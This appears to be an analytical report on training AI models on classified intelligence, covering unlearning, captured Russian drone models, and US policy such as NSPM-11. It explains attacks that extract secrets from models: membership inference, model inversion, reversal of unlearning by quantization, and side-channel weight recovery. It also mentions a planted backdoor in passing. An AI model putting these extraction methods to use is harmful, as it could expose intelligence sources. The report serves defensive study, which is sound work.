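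Much of the value also comes from combining the archives. For example, the Iraq analyst with access to both FERRY, which holds satellite reports, and LANTERN, which holds intercepted radio, can load both modules, but neither was trained on the two kinds of report together. Neither module therefore contains the patterns that would help her most, such as what harbour radio usually sounds like two days before the minelayers sail. FlexOlmo's results suggest that separate experts combine well on ordinary benchmarks, but nobody has shown that they combine well on a question whose answer is split between two secret archives.

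Modules leave two older problems in place. Software must still decide which modules to load, so a mistake in an access list exposes a whole compartment. A module trained on a narrow subject also reveals that subject to someone who compares it with the public original. The FlexOlmo paper suggests differential privacy for owners who worry about what others could extract from their expert, but this brings back the loss of quality.

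### Taking a report back

Agencies sometimes have to withdraw reports they have circulated. In 2004 American agencies recalled the reports of Curveball, an Iraqi defector whose invented account of mobile biological weapons laboratories had helped make the case for invading Iraq. With a retrieval system, staff can delete the files and their index entries, and later answers no longer draw on them. A model trained on Curveball's reports might go on describing the laboratories as real for as long as it was in use.

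Retraining without the withdrawn reports works if staff also find every paper that repeated them. Modules make this faster because the agency has to retrain only the affected one from scratch, and this may be the best argument for them. If the inspector is arrested and the agency wants to remove her reports, it can retrain the missile-plant module, perhaps in hours, and leave the others unchanged.

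The shortcut is unlearning, which tries to remove an item from a finished model. A common method reverses training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted passage. Adjusting them too much damages related knowledge, and the model may no longer be able to explain what a valve is. Developers therefore limit the adjustments and train on other text at the same time to preserve the model's general ability.

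Unlearning that changes a model's weights only slightly is easy to undo. In 2024 researchers tested several methods of this kind and found that the models kept on average about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight in 4 bits, a routine step for running a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%. Rounding the weights had reversed many of the small changes made by unlearning. A security officer could test and approve the full model, then send out a compressed copy in which most of the deleted material had returned.

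Anyone with copies of the model from before and after the deletion can also compare them for clues to what the agency tried to remove.

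## Captured drones and the models inside them

An agency can't retrain or delete a model that an enemy has captured. Models in a guarded data centre are seldom captured, but armed forces and intelligence agencies also put models in drones that fly over hostile territory, and some of those drones come down there.

### An American drone in Iran

On 5 December 2011 Iranian forces captured an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone, near the city of Kashmar, about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border. Iran said that its cyberwarfare unit had taken over the controls and landed the aircraft. The US government at first denied this, but President Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American and asked for it back. Iran kept it and in 2016 unveiled the Saeqeh, a smaller armed drone based on the Sentinel's design.

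Iran also claimed to have read the drone's records. In April 2012 General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said that the aircraft had been in California for technical work in October 2010 and had later flown over Osama bin Laden's hideout in Pakistan, two weeks before his death. Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, doubted that Iran could do what it claimed, and nobody has settled the matter in public. If Hajizadeh was right, Iran learned from the records where and when the Americans had been looking.

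Nothing public suggests that the RQ-170 carried a model for recognising targets. Some of the Russian drones that come down in Ukraine do.

### What Ukraine has found in Russian drones

Ukraine's military intelligence agency takes captured Russian weapons apart and publishes what it finds on a website called War & Sanctions. By early August 2026 the agency had identified 5,816 foreign-made parts in 202 weapon systems, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month* (2026). One recurring part is Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI models that costs a few hundred dollars.

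Ukraine's Defence Intelligence found a Jetson Orin computer in the V2U, a Russian strike drone that could search for and choose targets on its own (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Weeks later it found another, along with an infrared camera, in a new version of the Shahed drone (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). When the same module appeared in a Russian cruise missile in August 2026, the agency said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI (Censor.NET, *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*). That caution is sensible, since a computer in the wreckage doesn't prove that a model was running on it.

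The V2U's software is better documented. Bondar (2026) writes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the drone reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a free program for finding objects in pictures. Code from captured drones suggested that Russian engineers were also working on a cargo version. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, while those from October and November had no means of communication.

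The most detailed findings concern the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. On 6 July 2026, one killed three civilians near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone's Jetson module was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials told him they could therefore see the terrain pictures it used to stay on course and tell from its code which kinds of target it had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks.

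Only Ukrainian officials vouch for what was on that module. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two other downed drones were its own, but the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out. The agency says it publishes parts lists to build pressure for sanctions, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack* (2026). That gives it a reason to name chip makers but none to reveal what it has learned from the software.

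The lack of encryption saved the investigators a great deal of work. In *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026), researchers at a Ukrainian defence institution that dismantles Russian weapons say that reconstructing a piece of technology can take months or years, and that some electronic parts are nearly impossible to decipher without the manufacturer's help. They need four to six months to develop a countermeasure, while Russia can modify a drone again after two or three. Keeping a drone's design secret is therefore useful even if the secrecy lasts only a few months, whereas a human source's identity has to stay secret for life.

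No public case shows that a captured model has exposed an intelligence source, in Ukraine or anywhere else. This is only mildly reassuring, since a security service that caught a spy this way would want to keep the method secret. Estimates of what a captured model could reveal about its owner's sources have to rely on how such models behave and on experiments with unclassified ones.

### What a recognition model gives away

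YOLOv5 divides a picture into cells and makes three predictions for each. Each prediction consists of five numbers for the object's position, its size and a confidence score, plus one number for every category the model can detect. Its final layers therefore have 3 × (categories + 5) outputs per cell. The public version detects 80 categories and has 255 outputs. If a captured version had 51 outputs, the captor could work out that it detects 12 categories, even if its owner had deleted their names, and could identify them by testing the model on pictures of likely targets.

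The captor can also infer where the training pictures came from by finding which views the model recognises badly. Suppose an American drone comes down intact near the invented missile plant, with a model that recognises the plant's missile transport truck. The plant's engineers can photograph the truck from every side, by day and in infrared, and note where the model's confidence drops. If the model recognises the truck only from above, the Americans probably trained it on satellite pictures. If it also does well on pictures taken at head height from the back of the assembly hall, somebody may have taken photographs there. Few people ever stand in that spot, so the captor would have fewer suspects to investigate.

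Such clues can mislead. Developers routinely flip, crop and recolour their training pictures, and a good model recognises some views that were not in its training data. Developers can also train on computer-generated scenes, which supply every angle without a photographer. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia had been trained "in virtual reality". Generating accurate images of a secret missile would still require its dimensions, so the model would show how much its owner knew about the missile, but not how the owner had learned it.

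A captured model can also help in designing camouflage. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. If they had the drone's own model, they could test each arrangement against it before putting it up.

### Testing a particular photograph

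Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular item, works on pictures as well as text. The captor trains comparison models, some with a given picture and some without, and checks which group's confidence about that picture is closer to the captured model's.

Suppose such a test flags 10% of the pictures that were in the training data and 0.1% of those that weren't. The plant's security service has 100,000 photographs taken by its own staff, and thinks that a spy passed 1% of them to the Americans, who used them for training. If so, the test would flag 100 of the 1,000 stolen pictures and 99 of the other 99,000, so a flagged picture would be about 50% likely to be stolen, up from 1% before the test.

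Each of the 199 photographs on the list is about as likely to be a false alarm as a stolen picture. The list as a whole is far more informative, because false alarms are spread across departments while the stolen pictures are clustered. If the quality department took 5% of all the photographs, and every stolen one came from there, it would account for 104 of the 199. The service would know which department to search without being sure about any single picture.

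The same test is nearly useless when few pictures leaked. If the spy had passed on only ten, the test would catch about one of them, among 100 false alarms. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) addresses this problem with a statistical method that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged items.

Membership inference tests whether a particular picture was in a model's training data, so the captor also needs a copy of the picture. The plant's service doesn't have the Americans' satellite images, so it can't test for them. It does have its own staff's photographs and scanned documents, the material a human source is most likely to copy. Membership inference is therefore a greater threat to human sources than to satellites.

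### Small models and large ones

The 10% in the example is realistic for small image models. In 2022, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini at Google tested networks that had each been trained on 25,000 small pictures. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, their test identified 8.4% of the training pictures for networks that sorted pictures into ten categories, and 27.6% for networks that sorted them into a hundred.

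Large language models are harder to test. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applied the same kind of test to models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, training the comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens. The test did better than guessing, but in realistic conditions, given one passage from the training data and one from elsewhere, it ranked the training passage higher less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

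The main reason for the difference is repetition. Developers often train a large model on each passage only once, among billions of others, while they may train a small recognition model on the same few thousand pictures a hundred times. This test therefore works better on the model in a drone than on the far more capable one at headquarters. But Haritz Puerto and colleagues found in 2025 that methods that fail on a single document can still succeed against large models when applied to a large collection of documents.

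Florian Tramèr, who helped invent the data traps for stealing training examples, and three colleagues have argued that such tests can't prove a model trained on a given item. A false alarm rate measured on other material may be wrong, because someone who holds one finished model can't observe what it would have been without that item. Carlini's team avoided this problem by controlling which pictures went into each network, which a captor couldn't do.

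Tramèr and his colleagues allow an exception for items marked at random in advance. The plant's service could give each of the six people who know about the valves a copy of the same photograph with a different random pattern hidden in it. If a captured model later reacted unusually strongly to one of the six patterns, the service could compare that reaction with the model's reactions to thousands of patterns it had never used, and properly measure the false alarm rate. The method would work only if the Americans trained on that photograph and the pattern survived their processing. Nobody has reported doing this with a model, though security officers have long caught leakers by giving each suspect a slightly different document.

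Losing more drones may add to the risk, because an enemy can collect several models trained on the same dataset if the owner updates the software between flights. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) examines how privacy suffers when an attacker has access to several such models.

### Rebuilding the pictures

Model inversion works without a candidate picture. The attacker starts with a blank or random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the model's score for a chosen category, such as "missile truck". Matt Fredrikson and colleagues showed in 2015 that this could produce recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, given only a person's name. Face models are an easy case because each category is one person. Inverting a category that covers hundreds of trucks gives something like an average truck.

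Models often learn the background along with the object. Staff at the missile plant already know what their trucks look like, so they would learn more from the background of the reconstruction. If the outline of an overhead crane kept appearing in the image, the training photographs probably came from a building that has one.

In 2022 researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel rebuilt recognisable copies of training pictures from the weights of a simple network trained on only 500 pictures. Claims that inversion attacks work on bigger models deserve caution, because a second model usually judges the results. In 2025 researchers in Singapore asked people to judge the reconstructions instead, and found that the second model had accepted many that didn't resemble the person in the training pictures.

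### Signals from a running chip

Encrypting the weights should hinder all of these methods except guessing at categories, because the others work best with a readable copy. But an attacker may still learn about a model from the faint electromagnetic signals a chip gives off as it calculates, which vary with the work it is doing. In *TPUXtract* (2025), Ashley Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University used such signals to recover the design of networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices, identifying details such as the type and size of each layer with 99.91% accuracy.

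A similar experiment used the Jetson Nano, an older computer from the same family as the one in the Russian drones. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) reports that the chip's emissions made it easy to tell apart 15 well-known network designs.

An agency loses little when an enemy learns a model's design, because the agency usually started from a public one. Losing the weights is worse, and in 2025 researchers from the same group reported recovering weights from networks on Jetson devices, in work they called BarraCUDA. These are laboratory results that required working machines and specialist equipment, and a chip that hit the ground at speed may never run again. But some drones land almost undamaged, and The Kyiv Independent saw a jet-powered Russian one that had run out of fuel and come down in sand. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about adding protection to existing Edge TPUs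 against the measurements used in such attacks.

### Protecting a machine that may not come back

Pentagon policy since 2015 has required weapons programmes to protect critical technology against reverse engineering after a combat loss or a foreign sale. For a model, the easiest step is to encrypt its stored weights, which the Jetson Orin can do with a key held inside the chip. But the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, and a jammed drone can't receive the key from base. The key therefore has to be on board, and anyone who captures the drone gets it along with the encrypted model.

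Loading the key just before launch and keeping it only in working memory is safer, because that memory loses its contents soon after the power fails. A crash that disconnects the battery then also locks the model. But a brief power fault in flight does the same, and if the enemy is jamming the link, nobody can resend the key.

A tamper-responsive case erases the key when someone opens it. Its sensors work without any link, but a hard jolt might set them off by mistake, and under jamming the operator can't restore the key. The added weight and cost are minor on a large reconnaissance aircraft but not on a Molniya, which Bondar says originally cost about $300.

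Erasing the model when the drone is lost is harder, because the drone's software has to detect the loss. Even people on board can fail to destroy sensitive material. In 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan Island. The crew attacked their equipment with an axe and poured coffee into it before and after landing, but American investigators later concluded that they hadn't destroyed everything.

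A drone might treat a long radio silence as the signal to erase its model, but jamming also causes silence. Suppose jamming covers the last 15 minutes of a flight. A drone that erases its model after 10 minutes without contact will reach the target unable to recognise it. One that waits 20 minutes will still work, but if it lands intact soon after the jamming starts, soldiers have most of that time to reach it and cut the power before the erasure begins. The enemy could also jam drones to make them erase their models. The later V2Us couldn't receive an order to erase, since they had no modem.

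Keeping the recognition model at base avoids these problems. In one Russian arrangement that Bondar describes, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, which selects the target and passes its coordinates and pictures to the attacking drone. Anyone who captures the attacking drone gets one target, not a general list. But if jamming cuts the video before anyone has chosen a target, the drone has nothing to attack.

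As a compromise, some drones leave only the final approach to the onboard computer. Ukraine's Lupynis-10-TFL-1 flies the last 500 metres itself, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). In the ordinary version of the Molniya, the operator marks a target and the software follows the moving, high-contrast shape without identifying it. Such software contains no object categories that a captor could extract. The drone needs a working link until the operator marks the target, so a longer lock-on range helps. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the average range of recognition software in combat at one kilometre, up from 300 metres.

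Operators can also make the link harder to jam by using a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone. The cable gives off no radio signal, so recognition can stay at base, but Bondar notes that its weight reduces payload and endurance. Russia's response to jamming, putting everything on board, is the worst for secrecy because a captured drone then contains the model.

Training the field model only on data that the owner could accept releasing is the only defence that does not further reduce a drone's performance under jamming. The drone flies and recognises objects equally well with or without a link, and a captor who extracts every training picture learns little. Pictures for navigation are often easy to find. Ukrainian drones can correct their position by recognising features such as crossroads, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.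 Anyone can buy pictures of crossroads. However, if a drone carries pictures of only one route, a captor could still tell where it was going.

Leaving sensitive pictures out of the training data makes the model less accurate on every flight. CSIS writes that recognition models need constant new data from the battlefield as the enemy changes its camouflage, and the newest pictures are often the ones an agency least wants to share. If the only photographs of a new missile truck came from the quality inspector, a drone trained without them may fly past the truck, but training on them makes the inspector's safety depend on the enemy never capturing a drone intact.

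The same choice applies to Scale AI's intelligence-writing model, which runs on portable devices without communications. A language model can reveal whole sentences from its training data as well as hints about viewpoints, so a model that soldiers carry into the field should not be trained on real agents' reports. ODNI's rule that a model must run on computers approved for any information it could recreate supports the same conclusion, because no one can guard a device in a soldier's pack as well as a server in a locked room.

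## The rules: the 2024 guidance on foundation models and the 2026 presidential memoranda

ODNI's rule about approved computers, part of ICD 505, is one of the few public rules written for models that have learned classified information. Most other rules that affect such models protect something other than classified information. For example, ODNI's 2024 guidance on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses, was meant to protect Americans' privacy.

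The guidance applies Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, to foundation models. The order allows intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Each agency has its own procedures, known as Attorney General guidelines. Once an agency has "collected" information, its guidelines limit how long staff may keep it, who may see it and how staff may search it. Commercial models are trained on large amounts of information about Americans from the internet, so agencies needed to know whether buying a model counted as collecting that information.

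### Buying a model

The *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in full, gives the lawyers' view that acquiring a model generally doesn't count as collecting its training data. An agency acquires a model when it gets access in a way the public can't, for example by running a copy on government computers. Acquiring a model might count as collecting the data if the agency could get at the data in its original form, including by reverse engineering, and had the authority and intention to do so.

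Feldman writes that without this rule, an agency that bought a commercial model could arguably be considered to have collected "vast troves of personal data". The agency would then owe legal duties for records it had never seen and could not list.

The condition about capability excludes fewer cases than it seems. Researchers have extracted training text from ChatGPT without any special access, and the NSA could presumably extract more. Whether an agency has collected anything by buying a model therefore depends mostly on what the agency intends to do with the model.

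The guidance has a separate rule for model outputs. If a model returns information that the agency doesn't already hold, and an analyst copies, saves, supplements or uses it, the agency has presumptively collected it. For example, if an analyst asks about an American businessman and only reads the reply, the agency has probably collected nothing, but pasting the reply into a report would presumptively count as collection.

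### Changing a model

An agency modifies a model when it changes the weights, as in fine-tuning, and augments a model when it connects it to other data or tools, as in retrieval. If either process uses information that the Attorney General guidelines cover, the agency must follow those guidelines, including, "where applicable", the rules on use, querying, retention and dissemination. Staff must establish in advance that they have an authorised purpose and that the work complies. For information obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law on court-approved surveillance, they must also coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI.

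Prompts to a fine-tuned model may count as searches of its training data. If an agency fine-tunes a model on data collected under Executive Order 12333, the order's rules on querying apply to the prompts.

These rules would do little to protect the quality inspector at the missile plant. Her report on the valves is among the most sensitive the CIA could hold, but it names no American, so the guidance would probably place few limits on training a model with it. The full set of rules would apply to a recorded call in which the plant's manager haggles with a salesman in Ohio, because of the salesman.

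### Feldman's objection

Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues that the Attorney General guidelines assume separate records that staff can tag, search and delete, but a model's weights contain no such records. Under the Pentagon's version, staff may keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years, so if one document in a training set reaches that limit, the agency may have to discard the whole model.

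Sharing a model is also hard, because its user would need approval to see everything it trained on, and an agency can't share part of a model the way it can share only some files. Searches of unevaluated information must be narrow and justified in writing, but these rules are hard to apply to a prompt, which doesn't retrieve a record. If a model counted as a "system of records" under the Privacy Act, Americans could demand copies of what it held about them, and the Act lets them sue.

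Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to conclude that their agencies should not train models at all. The agencies would then make do with retrieval or buy commercial models, which would leave them dependent on the vendors and unable to inspect the training data. In Feldman's view, this replaces a manageable privacy risk with an unmanageable security risk.

Feldman is right that the rules are expensive to follow, but wrong that they have "no coherent application" to models. An agency could note the earliest deletion date in its training set and retire the model by then. Data that was four years old would leave only one year, but agencies are replacing models faster than that. An unexpected deletion order would still be expensive. ODNI's default for sharing models trained on secrets is much the same as the rule that Feldman calls unworkable. It is restrictive but clear, and separate modules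 allow an agency to share less of a model.

Feldman is most persuasive on querying. An analyst who asks a fine-tuned model to translate a sentence isn't searching for anyone, so requiring a written justification would protect nobody. But asking the same model what it knows about the salesman in Ohio affects him the same way a search would.

The evidence for Feldman's prediction about agencies is mixed. Feldman cites Defense Llama as evidence that fine-tuning is already happening, but it was trained on doctrine and law, so it didn't test the rules on collected information. The guidance didn't stop the Pentagon from planning to train models on classified data, which it was discussing in March 2026. But the Pentagon planned for companies to do the training, which is the kind of dependence Feldman had in mind. The guidance also does not authorise an intelligence agency to share a model trained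 on its collected information with anyone outside the agency, so a company would need separate approval to access the finished model.

### Testing the safe harbour

Feldman proposes a safe harbour, an exemption for models that meet certain conditions. Developers would have to show that a model doesn't memorize, have testers attack it, and filter personal details out of its answers. Legal duties would then depend on "what the user sees", not on what influenced the weights.

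The proposal relies on the idea that weights hold patterns, not records, and the experiments support that only in part. Noor and colleagues found that models rarely leak a secret they saw once but often leak one repeated many times. Feldman is probably right about passages that appeared once, but when a model can recite a passage, its weights are a copy, even if lawyers call them something else. One model will contain both kinds of passage, so no single rule for the whole model will suit everything in it.

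Feldman acknowledges that models memorize training data and argues that safeguards can reduce this. But testing can't prove that a model doesn't memorize, especially if it has a backdoor like the one Zhang and colleagues planted. Differential privacy does limit memorization, but it reduces the model's accuracy.

Filters work better on details with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Feldman cites a 2025 technique that cut leaks of personal details to zero while keeping more than 99% of a model's usefulness. A phrase like "an inspector with access to test results" is harder to filter because it looks ordinary without information about the case.

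A filter also doesn't protect against someone who has taken the weights from a portable device, because they can run the model without it. The safe harbour is therefore reasonable for its purpose, protecting Americans' privacy in models that stay on guarded servers. It would be a poor rule for protecting sources. Feldman doesn't propose it for that, but officials who need a quick test for secrets might be tempted to borrow it.

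### NSPM-11 and the power to switch a model off

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. They may customise models or build their own where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons. This makes the preference for commercial models official policy, though the security exception could allow a good deal of training on classified information.

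Agencies must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that missions depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, connect this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the national security agencies run on "AI infrastructure" they do not own.

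The clause concerns whether a supplier is able to disable a system, and a contract doesn't remove that ability. Microsoft could switch off Unit 8200's storage because it ran the servers, and a promise not to do so would have given Israel only a claim for breach of contract. A frozen copy of a model on the government's own isolated machines meets the requirement without such a promise, as Anthropic's evidence in court showed. If officials take the wording literally, they will have to move their most important systems onto such machines. That would also help protect secrets, because a supplier that can't reach a system to disable it can't read the questions analysts type into it.

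The clause does not oblige a company to supply the next version. To deal with reluctant suppliers, the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and this extends to subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" from the Biden memorandum. His main doubt is whether this administration will carry out the language on accountability. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, is harsher and dismisses the assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service".

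### Sharing models across networks

NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models, "accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave is a network, or part of one, with its own security controls. Customised technologies must also be available across the national security agencies "where possible". Under the fiscal 2026 Intelligence Authorization Act, the intelligence agencies' chief information officer must identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse without much modification, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*.

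Compartments are meant to prevent this kind of sharing. If a module were trained on the missile-plant compartment, anyone who loaded it from an exchange could question it about the plant. The memorandum does not contain the word "compartment" or the phrase "sources and methods".

The conflict may stay small in practice. The exchanges are for "mission applications common to the national security enterprise", which could mean tools such as translation models trained on public text. An agency can copy those from an unclassified network to a Top Secret one without exposing anything, although a tampered model could arrive the same way. Moving a model from a Top Secret network to an unclassified one could expose secrets, because cross-domain devices can't check weights for them.

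### Separating levels under NSPM-12

A week later Trump signed a memorandum on the security of the government's classified and other sensitive national security networks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) lets the NSA's director, acting through a committee of security officials, direct technical solutions for separating classification levels, "whether between systems or on the same system". The director also sets requirements for cross-domain devices and alternatives to them, and tests the products.

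A chatbot such as ChatDIA needs separation within the same system when people with different approvals share it. The NSA could use this power to standardise how retrieval software checks labels, which each agency and supplier now seems to decide for itself. But the memorandum is about networks and files, and mentions AI only in a reference to NSPM-11. Separation also works only on a store of labelled documents, not on a model whose training has blended information from two classification levels into one set of weights.

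All measures under NSPM-12 must protect sources and methods. The committee is to ask cloud companies for recommended secure settings, except those whose services support the most sensitive work, compartmented intelligence missions.

### Whether the 2024 guidance survives

NSPM-11 rescinds the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25) "and associated guidance", without listing what that includes. The 2024 guidance times its lawyers' six-monthly reviews from NSM-25 and directs agencies to follow the AI Framework, a set of risk rules that accompanied that memorandum.

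But the lawyers wrote the 2024 guidance while NSM-25 was still "forthcoming", and they were interpreting Executive Order 12333 of 1981, which NSPM-11 leaves in force. Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* also treats the guidance as a response to obligations under that order.

There is a further hint on the intelligence agencies' website that the interim guidance is still valid. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page now lists the interim guidance as applying to "Foundation SI Models", so somebody evidently edited the entry after that date and left it up. But the page also still lists the AI Framework, which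 is much more closely connected to NSM-25, so officials may have replaced the words without checking which documents were still valid.

The guidance probably survives, minus its references to the framework, but no public document settles the matter. Without it, the Attorney General guidelines would still bind any agency that trained a model on information about Americans, but agencies would lose the written assurance that buying a model doesn't count as collecting its training data. Feldman hoped the six-monthly reviews would lead to a revision, but none was public when Feldman wrote.

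### After the deadlines

Officials had until 3 September to produce a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex to NSPM-11. They had until 3 October to deliver the model exchanges, a strategy with baseline AI security practices, and standard methods for testing models. No governance policy seems to have been published. White House officials review the security strategy and testing methods before publication, so drafts may exist.

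In October the NSA (2026) joined other agencies in publishing advice on preparing for "super intelligence" incidents, though nothing links the advice to the memorandum. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that the NSA is setting up a mission centre for AI. It also reports that the CIA, whose director, John Ratcliffe, said it would take "smart risks", has opened a single office for dealing with companies.

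On 5 October the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a pilot programme that uses AI to help classify and declassify documents and data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If the pilot succeeds, the tool will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. The programme is attractive because the military has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. But a tool that holds the reasons for every decision would also show anyone who gained access to it what the department considers worth hiding.

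### What Congress has added

A December 2023 provision of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies for AI, including guidance on models that an outside company trained and an agency then modifies. The policies must also state when to test models against attacks on their privacy or integrity. In the explanatory statement to the fiscal 2026 act, the two intelligence committees said agencies should seek to evaluate a system's training data and weights before adopting it, and should avoid public models found to contain information on Americans that the vendor obtained unlawfully. These recommendations are not binding, and an agency can examine a closed model's training data only if the developer agrees.

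The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its fiscal 2027 intelligence authorization bill on 20 July. The Senate version, described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), deals more directly with secrecy. It would have officials review how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified, and whether their access controls are adequate for AI agents. DIA's plan for AI agents that message one another would depend on both the labels and the access controls. The Senate bill would also have IARPA study what happens when an adversary's AI systems interact with American ones.

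The Senate bill would also extend the ban on DeepSeek to products from any Chinese company on any of three government lists of restricted or military-linked firms. The CIA could still download Qwen or Kimi if their makers were on none of the lists. The fiscal 2026 intelligence act became law as part of the annual defence bill, and this year's defence bill was stuck in the Senate in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

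### The missing rule on weights

None of these documents sets out how to classify, downgrade or release weights trained on secrets. ICD 505 comes closest, covering how staff mark a model's output and which computers may run the model. For the weights, officials have to reason from President Obama's 2009 order on classification, which applies to information in any physical form.

Under that order, the weights of a model that could reproduce a secret look like derivatively classified material, since training generates the secret "in new form". They would take the markings of the most sensitive source and the latest declassification date among the sources. The order allows the identity of a human source to stay classified for more than 50 years. If a module could identify the inspector, the agency might have to guard the file, or prove that it had destroyed every copy, decades after the module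 stopped being useful.

Downgrading is harder to work out. An official can make a Secret version of a Top Secret report by removing the sensitive lines, but a model's weights can't be edited that way, and unlearning can leave the material recoverable. The dependable method is to train another model on documents that are already Secret. An official might instead rely on a finding under ICD 505 that the model can't "reveal or recreate" its training data. If the testers looked only at the model's answers, they could clear weights that still revealed the subject of that data to anyone who compared them with the original public model.

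The 2024 guidance at least partly covers releasing a model to an ally. It does not authorize an agency to share a model outside the agency if the model was trained or augmented with information the agency collected, and it leaves any proposal to do so to separate legal review. It doesn't explain what the reviewers should look for, though NSPM-11's classified annex or an agency's internal classification guide may.
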